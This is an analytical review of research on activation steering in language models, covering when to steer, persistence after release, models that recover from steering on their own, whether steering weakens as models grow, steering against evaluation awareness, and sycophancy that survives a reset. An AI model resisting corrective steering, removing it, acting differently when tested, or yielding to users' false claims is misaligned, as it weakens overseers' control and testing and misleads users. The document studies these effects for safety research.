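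On Llama, 96% of the prompts AltSteer steered were harmful, but its gate missed 23.5% of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold slightly reduced the missed share to 3.3%, but then only 65% of the steered prompts were harmful. The missed prompts may also be the ones that most needed steering, because the gate measures whether the model is already inclined to refuse and is therefore likely to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Refusal rates on the four harmful benchmarks did not rise with AltSteer, which fits this explanation.

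Waiting to steer until the response goes wrong avoids guessing from the prompt but delays the steering. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), a different group from Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, tested this in *Steering When Necessary* using questions that invite common misconceptions and a probe that checked Llama 2 7B's activations after every generated token. Their score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

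| When the steering acts | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 66.5 |
| After the probe detects a problem | 62.1 |
| Throughout the answer, if the question calls for it | 72.6 |
| Throughout every answer | 76.1 |
| From ten tokens before the detection, rewriting those tokens | 80.6 |

Steering after detection was worse than no steering. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it came too late, and the much better result from going back ten tokens supports this. But if lateness were the only problem, the score would have stayed near 66.5. The late steering must also have damaged answers that would otherwise have counted as truthful and informative, perhaps because it pushed the model suddenly in mid-sentence. It didn't do damage on every test, since on a multiple-choice version it was slightly better than no steering (35.0% against 33.4%). The conditions also differ in how many tokens they steer. The results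 are good evidence that waiting can lose the benefit of steering, but they don't show how much stronger the late steering would have had to be.

Steering every answer also scored higher than choosing answers from the question. Here, missed detections seem to have cost more than unnecessary steering.

How long does a detector take? Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the delay between the start of a hallucination, a stretch of text in which the model makes things up, and the alarm. The detectors accumulate evidence from token to token and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. To a first approximation,

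$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln N}{I}$$

where $N$ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and $I$ is the average evidence per token. Raising $N$ from 100 to 10,000 therefore doubles the delay. With $N = 100$ and all the information in the measured signals, the minimum would be about 1.3 tokens.

Real detectors were far slower. At that false-alarm rate, the best ones caught fewer than a third of hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Hallucinated stretches lasted about 11 tokens on average, so the alarm often came after the stretch was over. Waiting for more evidence may not help much. Itkin cites a study by Snel and colleagues in which the first token of a hallucination was fairly easy to detect, but detection on later tokens was close to chance.

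The responses were about 120 tokens long. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, and if false alarms occur independently, about 70% of the responses without hallucinations would trigger at least one. A controller that kept steering after its first alarm would then steer most of the responses that needed no steering. A false alarm does much less harm when the gate decides again at each token, as in CFP and CLABS.

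A delay matters more when a shift becomes harder to reverse as text accumulates. In the invented model of context carry-over, praise becomes more likely as its share of the earlier sentences grows. If ten frank sentences come first, lowering the probability that the next sentence is praise to 0.20 requires subtracting 0.15 before any praise has appeared, 0.20 after one sentence of praise, 0.29 after three and 0.45 after ten. A delay of 12 tokens, less than a typical sentence, would raise the required strength only slightly. A delay of 60 tokens, or about three sentences, would nearly double it.

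A system with two stable states would behave differently. In the cubic example with a disturbance of 0.5, the counter-input needed to push the state back rises from 0.115 to 0.885 as the state crosses from −0.577 to +0.577. Waiting longer after that does not raise it further. Under carry-over, the counter-input needed keeps growing as the text gets longer, although more and more slowly.

Some evidence suggests that a model's output is easier to damage than to repair. Itkin cites an experiment by Akarlar in which inserting a hallucinated state spoiled the continuation far more often than the reverse change restored it. That experiment compares directions of change, so it doesn't show how delay affects repair. To measure the effect of delay, one could start the same counter-steering 0, 10, 50 and 200 tokens after a shift, keep the number of steered tokens fixed, and find the lowest strength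 that works at each delay. If the required strength levels off early, that would point to two stable states. If it keeps climbing, that would point to carry-over.

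## Switching steering off: which behaviours persist and why

The simplest test of whether a shift sustains itself is to stop steering and let the model keep writing. If the behaviour continues, either the text already written or some lasting internal state is sustaining it. Liu ran this test on two harmless behaviours and found that one mostly ended while the other mostly continued.

### A neuron for Chinese and a neuron for multiplication

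Liu steers with a single neuron. Each neuron in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to its activity. Liu uses that vector as the steering vector, adding more of it to the activation, and calls the extra amount the dose.

Later layers rescale each activation to a standard length before they use it, so the dose matters only because it turns the activation towards the vector. The measure of this turn is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the vector. If the two start at right angles, as they nearly do for most neurons,

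$$\text{alignment} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

where $g$ is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. The trigger is the lowest alignment at which the behaviour changes, about 0.3 for both neurons over a short output. The collapse ceiling, 0.84 for both, is the alignment at which the text breaks down. In terms of length, the added vector has to be about 0.31 times as long as the activation to change the behaviour and about 1.55 times as long to destroy the text.

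| | Language neuron | Arithmetic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Example | "What is a computer?" gets an answer in Chinese | "3+4=" becomes "3×4=12" |
| First visible effect, well above the trigger | First token | Eighth token |
| Share still changed after release | 0.83 to 1.0 | 0.08 to 0.33 |

The effects are specific to these neurons. For each one, ten randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, steered the same way, never produced the change. Steering the language neuron worked even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English.

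Liu's other tests of these neurons used twelve prompts. Out of twelve, the release fractions correspond to ten to twelve prompts for Chinese and one to four for multiplication. Liu does not say what varied within each range. Even the two closest values, ten and four, would differ this much by chance only about 4% of the time. But the two neurons belong to different models, so the contrast might partly reflect how readily Qwen writes Chinese rather than a general difference between language and arithmetic.

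Switching off is the cheapest possible reversal. For multiplication it was usually enough, and for Chinese it usually was not.

### Words or a hidden state

After the release test, Liu steered the same neuron in the opposite direction. This should unlock the neuron if it had locked into a new state, but it leaves the Chinese words in the text. Liu cites the result as evidence that the text causes the persistence, but gives no separate figures for it. The dose needed to return the model to English is therefore missing, and it would be the most useful number for comparing reversal with prevention.

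That number might also be hard to interpret, because each of the two neurons changes the behaviour in only one direction of its vector. Pushing the other way does not produce the opposite effect, and a large enough push can make the text collapse without changing the behaviour. If counter-steering failed to restore English, that might be because neither direction of this vector produces English.

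In a control without steering, Liu gave the model an answer that already began in Chinese and let it continue. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with 0 of 12 when the answer began normally. If the opening made no difference, a split this extreme would occur about once in 200,000 trials. A Chinese opening is therefore enough to produce the persistence, and no neuron has to stay switched on. Liu concludes that the effect is momentum in the context.

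A hidden state could be stored outside the neuron, though, since the altered keys and values also remain after steering stops. The forced opening shows that these keys and values are unnecessary, but they may still contribute. With only 12 prompts, the true rate behind 11 successes could be from about 65% to 99%.

The opposite control would measure the cache's contribution. The model would process an English answer while the language neuron was being steered, and the test would be whether the continuation turned Chinese after steering stopped. Because the text would be English, only the stored keys and values would carry the effect of steering. Steering the arithmetic neuron also left altered keys and values behind, yet most answers reverted, which suggests that the cache alone may often be too weak to sustain a behaviour.

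Another of Liu's measurements suggests feedback through the text. Liu tracked how strongly the model preferred a Chinese next token to an English one, and how sensitive that preference was to the dose. The sensitivity grew as the model wrote freely under steering, by up to 36% in the fitted curve, but stayed flat when the model was given a fixed, unsteered text. The unsteered text presumably came with unsteered keys and values, so the comparison shows that the steered past matters, but not whether the effect comes from its words or its cached keys and values.

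Independent support comes from an experiment without activation steering. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o-mini continue its own output for 30 rounds and inserted new text partway through. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs switched to a new kind of output and were still producing it at the end, whether the inserted text was 5 or 400 tokens long. When the loop kept the full history, the share reached about 50%, but only with insertions of around 1,500 tokens.

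Those two figures differ in dose as well as memory. The fairer comparison is at 400 tokens and uses a looser measure, the share of runs that left their original kind of output and stayed away. That share was about 36% with clipped memory and about 50% with full memory. So keeping the old text helped a change to last, but by much less than the gap between the headline figures. In a related test, about 35% of pairs of undisturbed runs also ended in different places, so some of the apparent escapes must be ordinary sampling variation.

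If behaviours persist because of the text already written, multiplication may have reverted because a multiplication sign mainly affects its own calculation and the prompt still contains a plus, whereas each Chinese word makes another Chinese word the natural continuation. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Liu reports a forced opening only for language. The same control with "3×" as the opening, followed by a second sum, would show whether one multiplication leads to another.

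Text feedback seems to help create the arithmetic change. When Liu compared the probabilities of the complete answers without letting the model write, the unsteered model gave the sum about 33 times the probability of the product. At the most effective dose, the sum was still about 1.5 times as likely, yet the model gave the product when it wrote freely. The text it wrote on the way to its answer must have shifted it towards the product, unless the comparison was skewed because products tend to be longer than sums, a problem Liu acknowledges.

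### The delay near the trigger

The model took time to switch to Chinese when the alignment was close to the trigger. Liu measured this delay as the number of tokens by which the model had switched for at least half of the prompts. As the alignment rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the delay fell from 96 tokens to 24, 8, 3 and finally 1. Below about 0.18, the model stayed in English.

At an alignment of 0.20, stopping the steering within the first few dozen tokens would prevent the switch to Chinese on more than half of the prompts. At 0.28, at least half of the answers start in Chinese, so even stopping after the first token would have to reverse the switch in those answers rather than prevent it.

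Liu takes the lengthening delay as a sign of a continuous transition, in which a behaviour grows from nothing as the dose passes a single threshold. But responses slow near the thresholds of both continuous transitions and hysteretic switches, as in the slow crossing of the cubic system, so the delay alone can't distinguish them. A 2009 review of early-warning signals by Scheffer and colleagues, which Liu cites here, treats slowing as a warning of abrupt transitions too, including those with hysteresis.

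The steered feedback loop that Jones studied has both this slowing and two stable states. Jones proved that two different repeating texts are both stable at one setting, using arithmetic that strictly bounds rounding errors. The proof doesn't apply to Liu's neurons, but it shows that a growing delay isn't evidence against two stable states.

How fast the delay grows could in principle distinguish the two readings. Near the edge of a branch in the cubic system, the delay is proportional to one over the square root of the distance from the threshold, while at the simplest continuous transitions it is proportional to one over the distance. If Liu's five alignments were evenly spaced, the delay roughly tripled with each step of 0.02 towards the trigger, and neither rule fits all five delays, whatever threshold is chosen. Liu fitted a steeper curve with a threshold near 0.15 and declined to interpret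 its exponent.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model was waiting for an opportunity. Liu always took the most likely next token, so the answer turned Chinese at the first position where the push outweighed the model's preference for English. That preference is presumably weaker at the start of a sentence than in the middle of a word. If every position had the same independent chance of giving way, the delays would imply the following chances:

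| Delay in tokens | 96 | 24 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a position gives way | 0.7% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 50% or more |

We would expect roughly these chances if the preference for English followed a bell curve and each step in dose offset a little over half a standard deviation. Long delays would then occur because the preference was rarely weak enough for the dose to overcome, and once the first Chinese words appeared, they would lead the model to continue in Chinese. One could test this by recording the model's preference at every position of an unsteered answer and predicting where each dose should cause a switch.

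Only the language neuron shows the lengthening delay. The arithmetic change did not appear before the eighth token at any dose, probably because the model needs about that many tokens to write out the answer. Liu also looked for neurons that would make a model answer in JSON or reverse the order of a sorted list, and found none. The evidence for the continuous interpretation therefore comes from one neuron in one model, tested with twelve prompts.

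A range of doses with two stable states could also be too narrow to notice. At one temperature, Jones found two versions of a repeating text that were both stable only at steering strengths from 0.072907 to 0.072992, a range of about 0.1%. Liu's steps near the trigger were 7% to 10% of the dose, which is too coarse to rule out hysteresis this narrow, though it would have little practical importance.

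### Basins inside a single pass

Other work has found something that looks more like two stable states within the processing of a single token. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that the model largely absorbed small changes to its activations, though it did so less well along directions that correspond to a single feature than along mixtures of two features.

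Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the regions in which this happens. They rotated an activation through a full circle, passed every point on the circle through several layers, and measured how quickly the output changed with the angle. They call a region a basin if the output changes slowly there, because the layers are bringing different inputs closer together. Activations from real text lay in separate basins with a barrier of rapid change between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin.

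In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text each had their own basin. Steering from English towards Chinese had little effect on the language of the next token until the activation crossed the barrier. Finlayson and colleagues therefore set the steering strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point in the Chinese basin where the output changed most slowly. The table gives the results on 10,000 tokens from English web pages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

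| How the strength is set | Next token is Chinese | Next token is in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between average activations | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set for each token from the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trying them | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The basin rule closed about 40% of the gap between a fixed strength and the best possible choice on web pages. It closed only about 9% on Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned. This is reasonable evidence that the basins affect what the model writes next, though the practical gain is small.

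Basins of this kind do not by themselves imply hysteresis over time. A state moves into a basin across the layers of a single pass, and that process ends at the last layer. The next token starts a new pass from its own word vector, not from the basin the previous token reached. Only the text and the cache can carry a language from one pass to the next.

In one demonstration that extends over several tokens, Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of the response into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. But those tokens followed the opening of a refusal, which would probably have put their activations there even without steering. An unsteered run with the same opening, as in Liu's control, would show how much of the effect comes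 from the text alone.

Basins could still make hysteresis more likely, because they make the response to a gradual change abrupt. In an invented example, let $s$ be the share of Chinese in the last fifty words and $h$ the push from steering. Suppose the log-odds that the next word is Chinese are $k(s - 0.5) + h$, where $k$ sets how abruptly the model responds to the mix of languages. With $k = 3$ and no steering, the text drifts towards an even mixture from any start. With $k = 8$ it settles at either 2% or 98% Chinese. If the push then changes slowly, the text switches from English to Chinese only once $h$ rises above 1.07, and switches back only once $h$ falls below −1.07. This hysteresis occurs even though the example has no memory beyond the words already written.

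So Liu's forced opening is evidence against a bistable state held by the neuron, but not against one held by the model and its text together. The results so far look like part of a hysteresis loop. With steering off, 83% to 100% of previously steered answers stayed Chinese, while answers that had never been steered contained no Chinese. There is no evidence yet that this difference would last beyond the length of an answer.

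The two directions may also differ for a reason unrelated to history. Finlayson and colleagues found that the English basin in Llama covers a much wider range of angles than the Chinese or Greek one, so returning to English might take a smaller turn than leaving it, even if the text makes Chinese more likely. An experiment on reversal would therefore need to test a round trip starting from English and another starting from Chinese, to separate the effect of history from the model's bias towards English.

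## Models that recover while the steering is still on

A steered model sometimes returns to its original behaviour while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics throughout each response. One large model occasionally broke off its answer, wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to the user's question. They call this endogenous steering resistance because the correction comes from within the model, without any counter-steering.

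### Body positions and probability

The 38 questions were everyday ones, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that He and colleagues also used to break activations down into features. Each feature has an output vector, and adding it at every generated token pushes the text towards the feature's topic. McKenzie and colleagues excluded features that were naturally active in answers to the question. They also dropped the more abstract features where labels were available, because models seldom treat abstract steering as abnormal.

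Weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering produced gibberish, so for each feature the researchers looked for an intermediate strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, awarded points for addressing the question and avoiding the steered topic. It also split each response into attempts, but only where the model explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again". A response with more than one attempt counts as a restart, and also as a recovery if the later attempt improved on the first.

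In the paper's main example, Llama-3.3-70B explains how to calculate probability while a feature for lists of human body positions steers it off topic. It first recommends standing with the feet together and counting how often one feels a "zap" in the body. After giving a similar method for sitting, it writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologises and explains how to count possible outcomes. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

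The second attempt still contained an out-of-place reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends between materials. *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026), an essay from the company behind the study, describes the corrected explanation as "completely ignoring the ongoing distraction", which overstates the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the reference to the continuing steering. But Snell's law has no obvious connection with body positions, so the steering may have been disrupting the answer in general rather than pulling it back to that topic.

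### How often models recovered

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Restarts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering with vectors built from Wikipedia topics | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 associated features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

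The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, all had recovery rates below 1%. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, which is strong evidence that steering caused the restarts. The effect also occurred with the Wikipedia vectors, so it doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. The 70-billion-parameter model also restarted most often according to four other judge models.

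Some steered responses were on topic from the start, so they had no need to recover. Most steered responses were either largely on topic or completely derailed, and unsteered answers scored about 91. If derailed answers scored near zero, the average first score of 26 implies that roughly three in ten steered responses were fine from the start. Recoveries, which made up 3.8% of all steered responses, would then make up about 5% of the derailed ones.

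Only about half of the restarts raised the score, which is weak evidence of recovery. If both attempts had the same average quality, the second would still score higher nearly half the time, and a restart after a very bad attempt has plenty of room to improve. The size of the improvement is better evidence than its frequency. The instruction to get back on track made restarts about four times as common, but neither it nor fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction raised the share of restarts that succeeded.

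Model size may not explain the difference. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers and Llama-3.1-8B about 59% of the way through. They chose the earlier layer for the larger model because it gave better results, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. They also say their experiments cannot separate the effects of size from those of architecture and training.

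Recoveries may occur only within a narrow range of steering strengths. In a sweep of ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, they were most common slightly below the calibrated threshold. But the peak rate was only 1.0%, or about two of roughly 226 responses, which is too few to locate the peak precisely.

None of these rates includes silent recovery, in which the model returns to the question without writing that it had strayed. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual improvement, but it was unreliable. A person who rated 40 responses gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to those that the judge had scored at 8 or more. Smaller models might therefore recover too, but without writing "wait". Later layers can also absorb a disturbance within a single pass, as in the experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, and a count of restarts would not capture this. *Detecting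 the Disturbance* (2025) found that the part of an activation pointing along an injected vector shrank exponentially over later layers.

### Reading the text or resisting the vector

Off-topic text alone can make a model restart its answer, so a restart needs no special sensitivity to steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and had the unsteered model continue them. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under continuous steering on the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Steering appears to make restarts rarer and less likely to help, but the comparison is rough because the unsteered runs always began with off-topic text and the steered runs did not necessarily do so.

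This makes recovery late, because the model has to produce some of the wrong text before it can react to it. In Liu's language experiment, by contrast, an opening in Chinese usually led to more Chinese. An answer in Chinese can still address the question, while one about body positions is obviously off topic. The text already written can therefore sustain a shift or help end it, depending on whether it fits the request. We can't tell from the prefilling results whether the other nine in ten continuations returned to the question without comment or stayed off topic.

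What keeps the answer on topic after a restart? McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text for 447 recoveries, scoring their relevance to the question:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered from the start | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an unsteered, on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart, still under steering | 54.5 |

The first two rows amount to a small timing experiment. The same steering derailed answers less when it began after a stretch of on-topic text. The opening was as long as the text after the restart, so the answer may already have been nearly complete, with little relevant left to add. That would make the late steering look more effective than it was.

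The third row suggests that something besides on-topic text helps the model resist steering. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and propose that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may explain the rest. Selection could also explain the rest, because the row includes only restarts that had already worked. If about half of all restarts succeed, and the failures score no better than text steered from the start, the average over all restarts would be about 32, close to the 30.4 for a supplied opening. Scoring the failed restarts too would show whether any extra resistance remains.

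In the cubic system, an input beyond the end of the critical branch leaves only one stable state, and the system can't return while that input lasts. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to the topic under constant steering, so steering at these strengths had not made on-topic answers impossible. But the experiment can't establish bistability, meaning two stable states under the same input, because the accumulating text changes the model's input even when the steering stays constant.

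### Removing the associated features

McKenzie and colleagues looked for a mechanism by shuffling answers between questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. In successful corrections, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary answers, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. Their activity began to change before the model wrote that anything was wrong.

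Removing all 26 features lowered the restart rate by 25% and the recovery rate by 27%. These drops are about four and three standard errors, respectively, if the trials were independent. Removing random features of similar activity lowered neither rate. This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to recovery, though about three quarters of it remains without them.

The role of these features is less clear. About half were no more active on mismatched pairs than on matching ones. Several have labels such as hesitation or realising a mistake, so removing them might make the model less likely to write "wait" without affecting how well it distinguishes a bad answer from a good one. In a repeat on 20 new questions, recoveries fell from 12 in 239 trials to 9 in 238 when all the features were removed, but the repeat was too small to clarify their role. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim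 to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

### Could a useful intervention be undone?

If a model can counteract harmful or pointless steering, it might also counteract steering applied for a good reason. An engineer might start steering before a dangerous shift, keep the steering on, and still see the model return to the behaviour it was meant to prevent. This is an inference, because McKenzie and colleagues steered models off task and did not test steering for safety.

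The inference is most plausible when the useful behaviour conflicts with the request. A steered refusal fails to give the user what they asked for, much as an answer about body positions does, so the model might restart after reading it. Steering towards honesty is less likely to trigger a restart, because an honest answer still fits the question and contains nothing obvious to correct. Honesty is also abstract, and the study favoured concrete topics because models find abstract steering harder to recognise. One could test the inference directly by steering a model towards refusing harmful requests and counting the restarts that end in compliance.

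A model can detect steering without resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of them on new concepts. They then steered five of these models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the fine-tuning. This was partly because strong steering reduced the original models to nonsense, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning had also weakened the models' safety training, so the result doesn't show that detection itself makes a model easier to steer.

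*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed the steering altogether. The model called it on about 35% of turns under strong steering towards negative valence (roughly, unpleasantness), compared with about 7% under random vectors and 4% to 5% under positive steering. These calls were much more frequent than the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, but they depended on a tool that an engineer steering for safety could leave out.

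### The argument that steering may stop working

Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover and weak enough that it stays capable. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the range between these limits may narrow as models improve, until no usable strength remains. Better models understand their own text better and so may recover from stronger steering. The post points out that Llama-3.3-70B, which already recovers, dates from December 2024. It focuses on steering against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness went from early signs to complicating safety tests in about a year and a half, and the post suggests that resistance to steering could grow as quickly.

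The post also describes a small test that asked Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (the correct answer is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations on "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence about the bird. Five simple Python problems measured the loss of capability. Steering could make the smaller models answer "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the usable steering range also narrowed as model size increased.

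This is thin evidence for a general decline. The test used very few questions and the simplest steering method, a vector from a single pair of words. It also tried to override a fact that the models knew, which may be unusually hard. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the effectiveness of steering varied greatly by type. The post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. If so, the test shows a narrowing range but not the self-correction that is supposed to cause it. Commenters asked for steering at more layers and for better methods, and the author agreed that better methods were worth testing.

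Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that steering affected refusal less in larger models. The fitted curve puts the peak effect at 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion, so almost all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so its good fit is not evidence of how still larger models would behave. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the smaller Pythia models, where 5 of 23 concepts were steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion.

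The way researchers set the steering strength can create either trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. A fixed raw strength made larger Qwen3 models look easier to steer, because the same strength was a different size relative to each model's activations. When they set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Steering also worked in the models with 24 to 72 billion. But they measured changes in next-word probabilities, not recovery over a long answer or loss of capability, so their results don't rule out a narrowing range.

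*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) offers a better way to measure that range. Like Zhu and Zhu, Raj chose strengths under a limit on capability loss, and then checked each choice on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour and capability checks, and with a limit of three points, 72.7% did. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results do not test the forum argument, but repeating the procedure on models of different sizes would.

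Steering has so far kept working against evaluation awareness. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua used it on a model trained to behave differently under evaluation, making the model act as it would in deployment. Anthropic also steered against evaluation awareness in its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the amount of misaligned behaviour differed between steering conditions. In the forum post, the author accepts that more sophisticated methods seem to work on the strongest Claude models, and wants better experiments on resistance in models larger than Llama-3.3-70B.

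## Recovering a correct answer after a user has pressed a wrong one

A user can shift a model's answer by insisting on a wrong one, without access to the model's activations. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether models return to their original answers once the user withdraws the claim. Often they don't, and Shnaidman calls the remaining shift sycophancy hysteresis (sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes). This is one of the more direct measurements of reversal because each result can be compared with an undisturbed conversation, but Shnaidman tried to reverse the shift with words rather than steering.

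### From a clean conversation to a reset

Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong answer at random. The user pressed it three times, saying first that it might be right and finally that it was definitely correct, and the model answered after each message. The user then suggested ignoring this preference, and in a last message asked the model to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only.

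At each stage, Shnaidman recorded the probability of each option's letter as the next token, so random sampling plays no part in the results. The hysteresis gap is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{pressed answer after recovery}) - P(\text{pressed answer in a clean conversation})$$

The subtraction matters because models give some wrong answers substantial probability even without pressure. The table shows the average probability of the pressed answer for five of the fourteen model-benchmark pairs.

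| Model and benchmark | Clean | Pressed | After reset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | −0.058 |

On MMLU-Pro, the reset undid only a fifth of the rise in Mistral's probability of the pressed answer. After the reset, Mistral got 80% of the questions wrong that it got right in a clean conversation. Pressing shifted Qwen2.5-7B at least as far, yet on TruthfulQA the reset almost fully reversed the shift, and Llama ended below its clean level. How far a model moves under pressure therefore poorly predicts how well it recovers. The average gap over all fourteen pairs was 0.303, with 0.43 on MMLU-Pro and 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

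### Which repairs worked

Shnaidman compared the reset with seven other repairs. A pair counted as restored only if its averages were close to those of the clean conversation on each of five measures. For example, the gap had to be within 0.025 of zero, and accuracy could be at most one percentage point lower.

| Repair | Pressing text still in the context | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset | yes | 2 |
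| The user admits to having been wrong | yes | 2 |
| A system instruction says to ignore unsupported claims | yes | 2 |
| The model has to verify the answer internally first | yes | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | no | 11 |
| A reconstruction lists the question and options, without the user's claims | no | 12 |
| A fresh conversation | no | 14 |
| Truncation, which leaves only the reset message | no | 14 |

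Repairs worked well only when they removed the pressing text from the context. Even the summary includes only the fact that the conversation covered some answer options, not which one the user preferred. The fresh conversation was guaranteed a perfect score because its prompt is identical to the clean condition's. Leftover pressing can't explain the few failures of the summary and the reconstruction, which may be due to the unfamiliar wording of those prompts.

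The strict criteria also make the verbal repairs look worse than they were. Qwen2.5-7B failed on TruthfulQA after the reset, despite a gap of only 0.011, because its accuracy was 66.6% instead of 70.0%.

Deleting only some of the pressing messages narrowed the gap but did not close it. On five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the messages step by step, always keeping the final request for a reset. The average gap was 0.462 with all three messages, 0.408 without the strongest and 0.278 with only the mildest, in which the user says that the answer might be the wrong one and asks the model to reconsider. With no pressing messages it was 0.001. One tentative suggestion therefore produced 60% of the full gap, even after the user had asked the model to ignore it.

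An equally long neutral conversation left no gap (−0.007), so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect also appeared for pressed answers that were initially very unlikely. In the third of cases with the lowest clean probability, the pressed answer's average probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.23 after pressing and a reset. On the smallest Qwen model, Shnaidman also shuffled the option letters after the pressing. The model then chose the old letter no more often than chance, but still chose the pressed answer under its new letter in 55% to 60% of cases, compared with 73% to 81% before the shuffle.

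The control for merely mentioning the wrong answer is less conclusive. A single remark that some people mention the answer left a gap of 0.165, more than half of the 0.303 left by pressing. The wording clearly matters, since the gap fell to 0.072 when the remark called the answer incorrect and to 0.046 when it quoted the answer as a claim that shouldn't count as evidence. But the pressing repeated the answer three times and the remark gave it once, so repetition could explain some of the difference between 0.165 and 0.303.

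Shnaidman also found that adding a block of trusted evidence to the final message restored accuracy with the whole history in place. Average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the models chose the pressed answer in 4.3% of cases instead of 41.2%. However, Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' correct answers, which came close to giving the models the answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 90.3% with the evidence but averaged only about 37% in clean conversations, so most of the gain there consists of answers the models had never known, not answers they recovered. The result does show that a model can still answer correctly with the pressing text in its context if the counter-evidence is strong enough.

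### Carry-over from the user's words and the model's own

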